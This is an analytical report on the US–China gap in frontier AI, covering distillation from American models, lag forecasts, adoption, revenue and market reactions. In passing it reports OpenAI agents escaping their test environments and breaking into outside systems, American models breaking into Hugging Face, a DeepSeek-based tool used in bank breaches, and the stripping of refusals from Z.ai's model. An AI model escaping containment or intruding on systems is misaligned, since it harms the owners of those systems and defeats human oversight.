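Most of these inventions save computing power, so they help explain how Chinese companies train large models with fewer chips. They don't show where a model's particular skills came from. A company could use its own architecture and reinforcement learning, then teach the model to use software tools with examples generated by Claude. Epoch AI also points out that companies with a lot of compute produced the biggest advances, including the basic design of modern language models at Google and reasoning models at OpenAI. It sees no reason to expect companies with less compute to innovate faster.

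### Whether a follower can pass its teacher

A common argument holds that a company learning from American models can stay close but never overtake them. Even a perfect imitation would only equal the original, and it would arrive late because the company has to wait for the American model to become available and then train its own. If that takes three months, the American developer can spend that time improving its model.

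The argument about timing is sound, but imitation doesn't impose a strict limit on quality. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem 30% of the time. If a developer collects eight independent answers to each problem, the chance that at least one is right is

1 − 0.7⁸ ≈ 94%

The developer can check the teacher's answers and train only on the correct ones, and the resulting model may solve such problems more reliably than the teacher. The developer can also combine answers from several American models, each the best at something, then improve the result with reinforcement learning. Filtering fails when the teacher never solves the problem, because no correct answers remain. So a follower can become more reliable than the leader at things the leader can already do, but it needs its own methods to do things the leader can't.

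Interconnects gives the example of Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet, which was once ahead of the larger Opus, partly because Anthropic had distilled it well from versions of Opus. But Anthropic had full access to both models, which no Chinese company has. Interconnects calls it unlikely that a Chinese model will pass the American frontier through distillation, but rejects the claim that one never could.

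### Signs of borrowed ability

The clearest sign of home-grown ability would be a Chinese model that did something important before any American model could, since there would have been nobody to copy. That hasn't happened on Epoch AI's general index, where every frontier model since 2023 has been American. Kimi K3 ranks first at building web pages, but this is a narrower lead, which a follower can achieve by combining and refining what others have done. China's failure to lead overall doesn't prove that it depends on American models, because a country that invented everything itself but had a seventh of the compute would probably trail too.

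Another test is whether a model is weak at skills that American companies restrict. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a company that trained mainly on Claude's answers would collect few examples of advanced hacking. The Decoder suggested that this could explain why Kimi K3 did well on general tests but badly at hacking. The advisory's claim about Fable 5 makes this more plausible, although scaling01 notes that Anthropic released Fable 5 only 37 days before K3's launch. That was enough time to add examples near the end of training, but not to build the model around them.

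The suggestion is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak. K3 also did poorly on Epoch's preliminary test of advanced mathematics, where no filter would have kept Moonshot from getting American models' answers. The more likely explanation for both results is that Moonshot concentrated on coding, vision and office work. Z.ai's models also count against the suggestion. The agencies accuse Z.ai of distilling billions of tokens from GPT-5.5, yet CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in hacking than overall. The House chairmen's comparison of Z.ai's newest model with Mythos Preview is further evidence against it.

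Kimi K3.1 Pro then matched Mythos 5 on the British networks, even though Anthropic restricts access to Mythos 5. Attacking a network is different from writing browser exploits, so K3's original weakness may still have been partly due to a lack of examples. But Chinese companies can evidently get close to the frontier in hacking without easy access to the best American answers, and K3's scores are weak evidence at most that its other abilities came from Claude.

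The most useful evidence should come from what happens after American companies tighten their safeguards. An anonymous source cited by The Business Times partly blamed better safeguards for the delay to GLM-5.5. This is the most direct sign so far that losing access to American models' outputs hurts progress, but it is only one delay and one person's explanation. K3.1 Pro's strong performance in October suggests the opposite, though it may have come too soon to test the safeguards.

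The November chip rule complicates this test. Moonshot is more exposed to the rule than DeepSeek and also appears far more often in Anthropic's records, so if only Moonshot slows down, either the chip rule or the safeguards could be the cause. Models released in early 2027 will be easier to interpret because the rule probably won't have affected them yet. If those models fall behind mainly in the skills that Anthropic listed, such as coding and tool use, that would suggest distillation had mattered.

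### If American laboratories slowed down

The source of China's progress matters more if the United States slows its AI development. After OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and broke into outside systems in the summer of 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and OpenAI CEO Sam Altman joined Elon Musk in calling for slower development at the frontier, which supporters call pacing.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 1 December, argue that people should ask how large the gap would be if American laboratories slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into two parts. The home-grown part comes from China's own compute, researchers and data. The US-derived part comes from smuggled chips, distillation, practice environments bought for reinforcement learning, espionage and returning staff,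 and the help Chinese developers get from using American models. They single out distillation because its effect could be large and American companies have some power to stop it.

A calculation shows why the division matters. Suppose China is six months behind and both countries are improving at the same speed. American laboratories then slow down and block distillation, and the loss of distillation removes some share of Chinese progress. The table shows how long China would take to catch up if nothing else changed.

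| Share of Chinese progress lost | American laboratories at half speed | American laboratories stopped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 6 months |
| A quarter | 24 months | 8 months |
| Half | Never | 12 months |

With the same initial six-month lag, an American slowdown to half speed could end the American lead within a year or not at all. Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. The calculation also assumes steady speeds, but AI systems that speed up research could easily change them. If the safeguards failed, the slowdown would help China catch up, because its companies could keep learning from American models while those models improved more slowly.

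Six months is a fair starting estimate of the American lead on Epoch's index. In a reply to Abu Baker (2026), in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, StanislavKrym noted that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 162, a level GPT-5.5 Pro had first exceeded exactly six months before Moonshot put K3.1 Pro on sale. Abu Baker argues that American companies could therefore pause for a month or so without losing the lead. That seems right if the lead is six months, but K3.1 Pro was only 52 days behind on the Artificial Analysis index, where the same pause would use up more than half of the lead.

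Parrack thinks the United States has room to slow down, but warns that its lead is largely illusory if other countries can distil its models or steal their weights. A slowdown would give laboratories time to improve their security. Parrack also considers a slowdown partly reversible, because a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart and could do research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. That advantage would let it rebuild its lead, provided that Chinese companies couldn't copy the results again.

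## Adoption and what other countries gain

Chinese models have a great many users, however much they draw on American ones. People choose a model because it does their job at a price they accept, and a model well behind the frontier can meet that standard. Popularity therefore doesn't show that China has caught up, although some commentators take it as a sign that it has. Adoption could still narrow the gap later if users bring Chinese developers money and data for better models. Free weights also let countries that build no frontier models use AI they could not have developed.

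### Downloads and derived models

The most quoted measure of adoption is China's 41% share of Hugging Face downloads. *China is winning the open source AI race*, from daily.dev, gives that share for February 2025 to February 2026, when American models had 36.5%. *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), from Bot Mutiny, reports that the House committees gave the same 41% in November for the preceding year, so the committees may have been using an old number.

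Newer download counts cover individual developers. By mid-August 2026, Alibaba's Qwen models had about 2.045 billion Hugging Face downloads for the year, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's, according to *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) from CCPIT, a Chinese trade-promotion body. Alibaba advertises more than 3 billion downloads, including those from other sites such as China's ModelScope. CCPIT describes that total as cumulative, but Fortune (2026) reported that it covered only six months.

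Neither number measures how many people use a model. A server can add hundreds of downloads by fetching a new copy every time it restarts, and a company that serves a million customers adds only one if it downloads the model once. Coding agents now fetch models too, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), which summarises Hugging Face's August report. Models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads. No model released in 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded, so that list leaves out DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, which started the argument about the frontier.

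Derived models are a better sign of serious interest, because making one means changing a published model. Constellation Research reported that Hugging Face counted 151,448 models based on Qwen and 82,506 based on Google's models. Developers added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026. Many derivatives are only compressed copies that run on smaller machines, and the count does not show whether anyone uses them.

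### Tokens, surveys and American companies

OpenRouter is a service that passes customers' requests to models from many companies. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, Taboga (2026) used OpenRouter's data to estimate how much text the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI processed.

| Week beginning | All models (trillion tokens) | The four companies' closed models | Their share |
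|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

The four companies lost most of their share in six months, though their traffic nearly tripled. The other 77% includes American open models and models from smaller developers, as well as Chinese ones. But by the summer of 2026, the six most popular models on OpenRouter were all from Chinese organisations, according to 龙 in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* ("41%! Chinese open models overtake the US in downloads").

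OpenRouter attracts customers who want to switch between models and compare prices, while a company with an OpenAI contract usually sends its requests straight to OpenAI. OpenRouter is also small compared with OpenAI's developer service. Cloutier and colleagues reported in August that Fireworks, an American company that hosts open models, processed over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's service at the end of March. By that comparison, OpenAI's service handled about 140 trillion tokens a week in March, more than twice what all of OpenRouter handled in July. The Fireworks figure also shows that open models are heavily used outside OpenRouter.

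Fedasiuk (2026) wrote in *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks* that Chinese models' share of "global AI workloads" rose from 1% in late 2024 to 30% a year later. That is hard to believe as a share of all AI use, because the public mostly visits American chatbots. The News repeated an even looser estimate, that about 80% of American AI start-ups use Chinese open models, and didn't name its source.

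Surveys can reach people who use a model without paying its developer. In a May 2026 survey that SlashData ran with Mozilla, 79% of developers adding AI to their applications used open models and 71% used closed ones. But only 51% of the open-model users had one in a live product, compared with 63% of the closed-model users. So about 40% of these developers had an open model in a live product and 45% had a closed one. At large enterprises, 57% of open-model users and 73% of closed-model users had one in a live product. The survey covered open models from every country, so the share using Chinese models must be smaller.

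The House committees asked companies directly about their use of Chinese models. Airbnb said that a customised Qwen model on American servers helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts, and that another summarises around 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families, each costing at least $5,000 in computing and serving. Anysphere, which makes Cursor, sold its Moonshot-based model under its own name, and the model's origin became public only when an independent developer identified it.

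These cases show why the committees found the models' use hard to track. A company can download the weights without contacting the developer, adapt and rename the model, and put it inside a product whose buyers never learn where it came from. Spending is a poor measure of use when users pay the developer nothing. IANS reported that the committees want suppliers to provide an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product. The committees called the three companies illustrative, and three examples cannot show how common Chinese models are across American business.

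### Which models scientists use

Research papers avoid some of these problems because they usually name the models their authors used. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21.3 million papers for model names. One classifier checked that a word such as "Gemini" or "Llama" referred to the AI model, and another separated papers whose authors had used a model from papers that only mentioned it. Dunivin also removed passages in which authors disclosed using AI to help write the paper. That left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026.

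Dunivin focused on papers that used only one family of models, such as GPT or Qwen. These papers are better evidence of what researchers prefer, because researchers who test many families will include popular ones whatever they think of them. In the first half of 2026, 44.0% of the 16,125 single-family papers used an open-weight family. Qwen accounted for 49.9% of these open-weight papers, and all Chinese models, including Qwen, accounted for 60.5%. Chinese open models therefore appeared in about 27% of all single-family papers, compared with 44.2% for OpenAI's GPT models, which had 80.9% in 2023.

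Much of the Chinese models' popularity comes from China. Among papers that used a single model family, Dunivin estimated that 37.1% of those affiliated with a Chinese institution used a Chinese open model in 2026, compared with 9.2% of those with no visible link to China, after adjusting for date and field. A general preference for openness doesn't explain the difference, because papers from Chinese institutions were slightly less likely than the others to use non-Chinese open models. But use of Chinese open models also grew abroad, from 0.3% of papers with no visible link to China in 2023 to 9.2% in 2026.

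The split by country is less certain than the totals. Dunivin could identify the country of a first or last author for only about 40% of the 2026 papers that used Qwen. Jin and colleagues found that Chinese and American researchers engage with Chinese open models at broadly similar rates. That finding may be compatible with Dunivin's split, since a paper can discuss or compare Qwen without relying on it.

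Jin and colleagues found almost no mentions of Chinese models in American patents, although researchers at American companies write openly about these models. The team suspects that lawyers prefer not to name Chinese technology. Publication delay may also explain some of the absence, because patent applications usually become public 18 months after filing and most Chinese models became popular only in 2025.

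### Revenue

Chinese developers earn far less than their models' popularity would suggest. Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI, about 2% of the $4.5 billion that Epoch AI estimated for Anthropic. The 2026 figures project recent sales over a full year. Taboga puts Moonshot's revenue at about $300 million as of June, while Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's above $65 billion in August, more than 200 times as much.

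Z.ai's revenue has doubled every year since 2022. At that rate, it would need more than nine years from 2025 to reach Anthropic's August level. Investors evidently expect faster growth, since they valued Z.ai at $65 billion in mid-July, about 620 times its 2025 revenue.

Mozilla estimates that open models handle roughly a third of AI use but earn 4% of the revenue. If so, closed models earn about twelve times as much for the same amount of use. The estimate of use is doubtful because Mozilla relied on OpenRouter's data, according to Carey (2026) in *Mozilla Report*, and Mozilla's chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy. But the imbalance is so large that a moderate error would not remove it.

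### Wide use and the frontier

DeepSeek's record in 2025 shows that adoption of a company's models can grow quickly while they still trail the best in capability. CAISI found that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January, but in the same evaluation the best American model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks than DeepSeek's best. Stanford HAI wrote that R1 and V3 were appealing because they were free to adapt, cheap to run and good enough for many uses. Cloutier and colleagues wrote that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. That is surely an exaggeration, but R1's fame clearly far exceeded its usefulness.

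The same is true in science. Kimi models are among the closest Chinese rivals to the frontier, yet they were the only model family in just 19 of the 16,125 papers from 2026. Publication delays explain part of this, and K3 came out too late to count. Qwen's range of small models probably explains more, since universities can run them on their own machines.

Companies' efforts to save money can raise the Chinese share without any change in the models. According to 龙, the bank UBS found in June that about 60% of companies had limited their AI spending in some way. A common method is to send simple tasks to cheap models and keep expensive models for complex reasoning and important code. A company that does this may send most of its tokens to a Chinese model while still trusting an American model more with the hardest work.

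Demand at American prices is better evidence of capability than free downloads. Moonshot priced K3 like a near-frontier model and had to pause new subscriptions within days because it could not meet demand. Cloutier and colleagues think K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic rich. This suggests Chinese models now compete for difficult work, which R1 seldom did. But a company short of chips can reach capacity with a modest number of customers, so the pause is weak evidence of how K3 compares with the best American models.

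### How use could narrow the gap later

The simplest way users can help a developer improve its next model is by providing revenue, which pays for chips and researchers. Chinese developers earn little from their open models, though the House Homeland Security Committee sees licence terms like Moonshot's as the start of a "monetization phase". In Taboga's figures, the four American companies' traffic on OpenRouter grew nearly fortyfold in the 18 months after R1, so the popularity of Chinese models has not stopped these companies from finding more customers to fund their research.

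User feedback could matter as much as money. A company that serves its own model sees users' questions, corrections and abandoned tasks, and can train on them if its terms allow. Alibaba gets none of this data from Airbnb's 80,000 exchanges a day unless Airbnb shares it.

The best evidence for an indirect benefit comes from developers' improvements to open models. Jin and colleagues compared official open models with versions that outsiders had trained further, and the best of those versions repeatedly matched or beat the originals in every size class. Chinese companies can study and use such improvements, but so can American companies, as Anysphere did with Moonshot's model. The gains also shrank as models grew, so they should help less at the frontier.

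Wide use might also let China set technical standards. Jin and colleagues found that Chinese policy documents link open AI to common interfaces and standards, and the House chairmen quote researchers at a state academy who hope for "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". So far this lock-in looks weak. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one embedded model could take up to six months, but that it could switch most other uses almost immediately. Meta's Llama was once the standard open model family, but its share of papers using more than one model family fell from 58.7% in 2024 to 41.3% in 2026. Llama's early popularity did not keep researchers using it or put Meta at the frontier, and Qwen could lose its users in the same way.

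### What investors believed

Share prices are another measure of a release's significance, though they reflect investors' beliefs rather than the models themselves. Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, compared price changes around the releases of R1 and K3, measured from the close on the first day of each period to the close on the last.

| | DeepSeek-R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
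|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 index | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| MiniMax | Not listed | −17.1% |
| Z.ai | Not listed | −35.1% |

The American market fell by the same amount after R1 and K3, but different companies lost the most. Taboga argues that investors took R1 as a sign that good models might need far less computing, which would reduce Nvidia's chip sales. K3 was expensive, so they saw it instead as another strong supplier. The biggest losses fell on Chinese companies that sold similar models and had no large cloud or consumer business to protect them. Futures linked to Anthropic and OpenAI fell by only 1.8% and 5.0%, although these trade on cryptocurrency exchanges and may not accurately reflect the companies' value.

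On this reading, investors did not treat K3 as proof that the leading American laboratories had lost their advantage. The evidence is weak because Taboga did not try to separate the effect of the releases from that of other news. Both periods were during an earnings season, and the July one also coincided with renewed fighting between the United States and Iran and a wider fall in chip stocks.

Investors were wrong to fear that R1 would reduce demand for chips, because cheaper AI led people to use much more of it. Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter a year later.

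### What free weights do for other countries

Chinese state media present open models as a gift to poorer countries. The news agency Xinhua wrote in *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (Guangming Online, 2026) that these models could bridge a global "intelligence gap". This is partly true of access to AI. A country that can run Kimi K3.1 Pro has a model only a few months behind the American frontier, even if its own developers are years behind.

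Open weights also protect against losing access to closed models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts how in June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get licences before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced models. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. Woodward and Rogoyski, who work in Britain, class every country except the United States and China as dependent on foreign developers to some degree. They recommend open models as one safeguard, alongside negotiated guarantees of access and computing shared with neighbouring countries.

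A British company that had kept a copy of GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek V4 Pro could have carried on working that month, though with a model six to eight months behind the frontier by CAISI's estimates. That lag would be tolerable for customer service but serious for defending a network against attackers with newer models.

Running a large model still takes hardware. Renting a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips costs about $500,000 a year at late-November prices. A ministry or a large university can afford that, but one server can't meet a whole country's needs. Under the November chip rule, a government in Brazil or Indonesia that adopts Chinese weights to avoid depending on American models may still need US government approval for the chips to run them.

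Users also need technical skills. SlashData found that developers using open models struggle with deployment, scaling and maintenance, which the seller handles for customers of a closed model. Where engineers are scarce, a paid service may be cheaper than running a model with free weights.

Attackers gain access to these models too, as South Korea's experience shows. In late September and early October, someone breached several of the country's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House chairmen, citing public reports, say the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. They also report that removing most of the refusals from Z.ai's newest model costs an estimated $4,400. Defenders can use the same models. Stan (2026) reported in *Hugging Face CEO* that Hugging Face turned to a Chinese model to investigate how American models had broken into its systems.

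Countries that adopt Chinese models also depend on decisions in Beijing. If China kept its next models at home, as the House chairmen say it has reportedly considered, foreign users would have only ageing copies unless they found another supplier. Some governments have already limited their exposure. Taboga notes that Australia banned DeepSeek's products from federal government systems in February 2025 and the Czech government adopted a similar restriction that July.

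Free weights do much less to help a country develop frontier models. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the US and China together account for about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI. The cost of the most advanced models has been multiplying by 2 to 3.5 each year. Even Z.ai, which is frugal by American standards, spent $216 million on research computing in a year, more than 400 times the cost of renting that one server.

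Local developers can adapt open models to their own languages and industries without training one from scratch. Anysphere built a flagship product that way, and a company in Seoul or London could do the same. But free Chinese models also compete with any base model that local developers build. Mistral, the main European developer of open models, appeared in 20.6% of multi-family papers in 2024 and 12.1% in 2026. Dunivin's data can't show whether Qwen caused that decline. Still, a government paying for a national model now has to persuade its own researchers to choose it over a free one from Alibaba.

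## Forecasts of the gap and how far each indicator should move them

People have published forecasts of the gap since at least January 2024, so some can now be checked. Most were too vague to score because they lacked a date, a size or a test. The precise ones mostly concern a single leaderboard.

### Forecasts from 2024

The forecasting site Metaculus opened two questions about Chinese AI on 11 January 2024. On the first, *Will there be a frontier Chinese AI model before 2027?* (2024), 37 forecasters gave an 81% chance of Yes. Metaculus resolved it as Yes five weeks after opening it, but no Chinese model passed GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index until that May. "Frontier" must have meant something well short of the best model, so the correct forecast is little evidence that anyone foresaw China's progress.

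The second question, Metaculus' *If at least one frontier AI model has been trained* (2024), was whether China would train a frontier model mainly on Chinese chips before 2027, assuming it trained one at all. Its 27 forecasters gave this a 71% probability, and Metaculus is due to settle the question on 1 January 2027. The forecast looks poor if "frontier" means the level of Kimi K3, which reportedly depended on Nvidia chips abroad. But if the threshold is as low as in the first question, Huawei's Pangu Ultra MoE might count.

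Epoch AI's 2024 report on open models correctly predicted that their lag behind closed models would shrink. Its lead researcher, Ben Cottier, told TIME that the best open model matched closed ones "with a lag of about one year". *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives the report's range as five to 22 months, depending on the task, and adds that Epoch expected the gap to close rapidly. By October 2025, Epoch put the average lag at about three months. Many people had expected Meta's Llama 4 to lead the open models, but it disappointed them, and DeepSeek did most of the catching up.

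That forecast can't be scored properly, because "rapidly" doesn't specify a date and Epoch changed its method between the two estimates. The gap didn't close on some tests. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* used WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and found that neither DeepSeek-R1 nor its May 2025 update had caught up with OpenAI's o1.

In autumn 2024, Air Street Press (2024) wrote in its summary of the annual *State of AI* report that the gap between open and proprietary models "appears to be no more". Its evidence was Llama 3.1-405B, which had caught up with proprietary models that summer. But before the report came out, OpenAI had reopened the gap by releasing o1-preview, whose early results the same summary described as stunning.

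### Questions about a Chinese lead

The best-drafted question, *Will a Chinese-made AI beat o3's December score on Frontier Math*, set a target of 25.2% by the end of 2025, the score OpenAI's o3 had reached in December 2024. Later, higher o3 scores would not raise the target. Models built only for mathematics counted, and any model could use unlimited computing. If the test changed too much for fair comparison, the question would settle at the market price. Few published forecasts about the gap have rules this clear, though a Yes would have shown only that China had reached an American score up to a year old.

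On the betting site Polymarket, a Yes bet on *Will a Chinese company have the best AI model by December 31?* pays out if a Chinese model has the highest overall text score on Arena at any time before the end of 2026. In May the price implied a 9% chance, but people had traded only about $10,600, so it reflects few opinions. Kimi K3 passed Claude Opus 4.8 on that ranking in July, but that is not enough to win the bet. A Yes is easier to reach than it sounds, because one day in first place is enough and Chinese models rank highest in the days after a launch.

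State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* makes a similar prediction, that a Chinese laboratory will overtake the American-dominated frontier on a major leaderboard such as Arena or Artificial Analysis. Someone could argue that this has already happened, because K3 came first in Arena's comparison of web-page building, but K3.1 Pro stayed below Claude Opus 5.5 on the general Artificial Analysis index. State of AI also discusses whether a Chinese model will hold first place long enough to change the market's perception, but nobody could settle a bet on that.

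### Bets from 2026

*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) makes the most precise forecast, though not a serious one. Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, fitted a straight line to the open models' lag on the Artificial Analysis index. The lag had shrunk since the summer of 2024, and the line reached zero on 3 December 2026, about six months after the article was published.

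On that day, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still well behind on the index Dborin had used. EconoTimes put its score at 46 to 47 points, down from 55 in October. The model had not become worse, so Artificial Analysis must have revised the index. This is another reason to write down in advance what happens to a forecast if the test changes.

Dborin had also repeated the calculation on 18 separate benchmarks and found that the average lag was flat at just under five months. In coding, open models had gone from 15 months behind to one or two, but on most other tests their lag had grown moderately. The flat line predicted the following months much better than the falling one, since the lag between K3 and K3.1 Pro probably averaged nearly five months. A line that runs to zero is also doubtful in general, because a follower saves time by learning from the leader and has less to learn as it gets closer.

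In February, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that the gap was holding at about six months and that a lag of six to nine months was by far the most likely future. Whether that was right depends on the measure. Epoch AI's average of four months for early 2026 is below that range. But Epoch AI also found that the frontier on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace the average gap of eight points equals about seven months, which is within the range. CAISI's estimates for V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 also fall within it.

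Lambert's forecast that open models would stay close in coding has held up better. Lambert reasoned that developers can train on public code and check answers automatically. In Moonshot's published figures, reproduced in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026), K3.1 Pro trails Claude Opus 5.5 by less than a point on Terminal-Bench 4.0. On a related test of scientific computing, however, it scores 38.1 against 68.1 for GPT-6 Astra.

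Lambert published a longer list of bets in Interconnects in mid-2026. He predicted that Chinese open-weight developers would be the first to have trouble raising money, perhaps before the end of the year, and that American open models would slowly regain users from early 2027. He also expected closed models to pull clearly ahead, and he did not expect changes in access to distillation to decide the balance. The bet on users can be checked against user counts, but not until early 2027. The bet on funding will be hard to score even if Chinese models fall behind in 2027, because the November rule on rented chips could also cause that.

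### Eight months after GPT-5.5

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026. If the lag stays at the eight months CAISI estimated in its report on V4 Pro, the first Chinese model as capable as GPT-5.5 should appear around 23 December. CAISI did not make a forecast in that report.

Kimi K3 came out twelve weeks after GPT-5.5. If the lag were eight months, K3 would have matched the American frontier of mid-November 2025. scaling01's provisional estimate from Epoch's index put the lag at 4.4 to 5.3 months, which makes K3 level with models from February or early March 2026. That is about three months better than an eight-month lag would predict, though still short of GPT-5.5. K3's result in advanced mathematics, where it trailed a model from December 2025, fits an eight-month lag better. UK AISI and CAISI published only hacking results for K3, and CAISI's overall hacking score for it came from a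 single benchmark, so that score has a wider margin of error than the scores for other models.

K3.1 Pro also arrived earlier than an eight-month lag would imply. Moonshot put it on sale on 23 October, exactly six months after GPT-5.5. With an eight-month lag, it would have been level with American models from late February. On Epoch's index, the first model to exceed its score was GPT-5.5 Pro. On AISI's new simulated networks, K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, a model from June. The evidence outside CAISI therefore points to a lag of four to six months for this model. CAISI's comparison for GLM-5.2 in July also implied a lag of six months.

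CAISI could settle the matter by giving K3.1 Pro the same tests it gave V4 Pro, on which GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If K3.1 Pro reached that score, the lag at this level would be six months at most. If it fell short, the lag would probably exceed eight months, because Moonshot and Z.ai are unlikely to release their next flagships before 2027 and few other Chinese models could reach 1,260 by 23 December.

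### How much a reading should move a forecast

A result is useful evidence that the gap is closing if it is much more likely when the gap is closing than when the gap is steady. An impressive result that is about equally likely either way should hardly change a forecast.

The two months without a new Chinese flagship after K3 were weak evidence about the gap. Moonshot's major releases have come about six months apart, so a pause that long was likely whether or not the gap was closing. 佘 describes how people in China nevertheless asked whether the country's models were finished. Some took the silence as proof that Chinese developers had depended on distillation, since American companies had just tightened their defences against it. Then K3.1 Pro appeared and 佘 wrote "China is back". Excitement at a launch is also weak evidence, because it recurs whether or not the gap is closing. Lambert notes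 that an open model sets off talk of convergence every four to six months.

To make this exact, a forecaster can write the belief as odds, the chance that the gap is closing divided by the chance that it is steady, and update them:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the reading if closing ÷ chance of the reading if steady)

The probabilities below are invented to show the method. The last column gives the forecast if the tests are run and the short lag does not appear.

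| Invented reading | Chance if closing | Chance if steady | Ratio | Forecast, starting from 50% | Forecast, starting from 20% | No short lag, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-month lag on public tests | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 60% | 27% | 40% |
| Lag under three months on held-out tests | 50% | 10% | 5 | 83% | 56% | 36% |

Even odds are 1 to 1. Multiplying by 1.5 gives 1.5 to 1, or 60%, and multiplying by 5 gives 5 to 1, or about 83%. The held-out result has the larger ratio because it is less likely to occur unless the gap has narrowed. A well-timed release or some tuning can produce a two-month lag on public tests while the underlying gap stays the same. So far nobody has reported a general lag under three months on held-out tests, and Ihle (2026) found a lag of eight to ten months.

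A forecaster should multiply the two ratios, which gives 7.5 and a forecast of 88%, only if the readings are independent of each other both when the gap is assumed to be closing and when it is assumed to be steady. Usually they aren't. For example, K3's place on Arena, the Axios headline and the fall in AI shares that week all followed from one release. Three independent readings with a ratio of 1.5 each would move a forecast from 50% to 77%, but if the second and third only repeat the first, the forecast should rise only to 60%.

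Forecasters also need to define "closing" before they assign it a probability. They could define it as an average lag in 2027, on a fixed set of tests, that is at least two months shorter than in 2026. "Widening" would then mean a lag at least two months longer, and "steady" anything in between. To update on an indicator, the forecaster multiplies the probability of each of the three outcomes by the chance of seeing the indicator's reading if that outcome were true, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

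### The indicators compared

| Indicator and what it measures | Leads or follows capability | How it can mislead | Favours closing | Favours steady | Favours widening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Public tests:** months since an American model reached the same score | Follows | Developers tune models to tests; lag is shortest on release day | Average lag falls for a year on unchanged tests | Lag drops at each release, then grows back | Each new flagship starts further behind |
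| **Held-out tests:** the same lag on unseen questions | Follows | Few tests, uneven subjects, no outside checks | Several testers find a lag under three months | Each tester finds about the same lag as in 2026 | The same testers find a lag several months longer |
| **Training cost:** money spent to reach a given level | Follows; companies publish it late or never | Omits experiments; followers pay less anyway | Same level and date, for the same full cost or less | Same level months later, at the saving expected of a follower | Costs rise while models fall further behind |
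| **Token price:** what customers pay | Follows | Discounts and subsidies | Customers pay American prices for difficult work | Chinese models sell at a stable discount | Discounts grow but customers with difficult work still leave |
| **Compute:** chips available for research and training | Leads, probably by several months | Hidden rental and smuggling; chips busy serving users | China's share of research compute rises | Share stays about the same | Share falls and flagships come later |
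| **Distillation:** progress after American companies tighten access | Leads | The chip rule took effect at about the same time | Chinese models do important things first | Lag stays the same despite tighter access | Lag grows, most of all in coding and tool use |
| **Adoption:** downloads, traffic and sales | Mostly follows; revenue can lead | Good-enough models attract users; downloads count machines | Revenue pays for much larger research budgets | Use grows but revenue stays small | Users return to American models for difficult work |

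Results on held-out tests deserve the most weight, especially when two testers agree. A fall in the average lag on public tests deserves the next most, because a full year of data removes the effect of launch days. A single release-day figure should move a forecast by a few percentage points. A large change in China's access to compute should move a forecast for late 2027 more than one for early 2027. Download counts and price cuts should barely move a forecast of capability. Training costs could matter a great deal if developers published comparable figures.

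### What forecasters cannot see

All the lag estimates compare released models. To estimate the distance between what two developers have in-house, a forecaster has to allow for how long each held its model back:

in-house lag = public lag + American holding time − Chinese holding time

Kimi K3.1 Pro went on sale 52 days after Claude Fable 5.1, the American model it matched on the index Raschka used. If Anthropic held Fable 5.1 for 114 days before release and Moonshot held its model for 30, the in-house lag would be 136 days, more than twice the public one. Both holding times are guesses, though the first is the figure Cloutier and colleagues estimate for Fable 5.

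A change in the holding time is more misleading than a constant holding time, which leaves the trend intact. If American companies began holding models for four months instead of one, perhaps for safety testing, the public lag would shrink by three months even though research in both countries had gone on as before. The lag on held-out tests would also shrink, because testers mostly compare public models. A forecaster who counted the two lags as separate evidence would become confident that the gap had narrowed when it had not.

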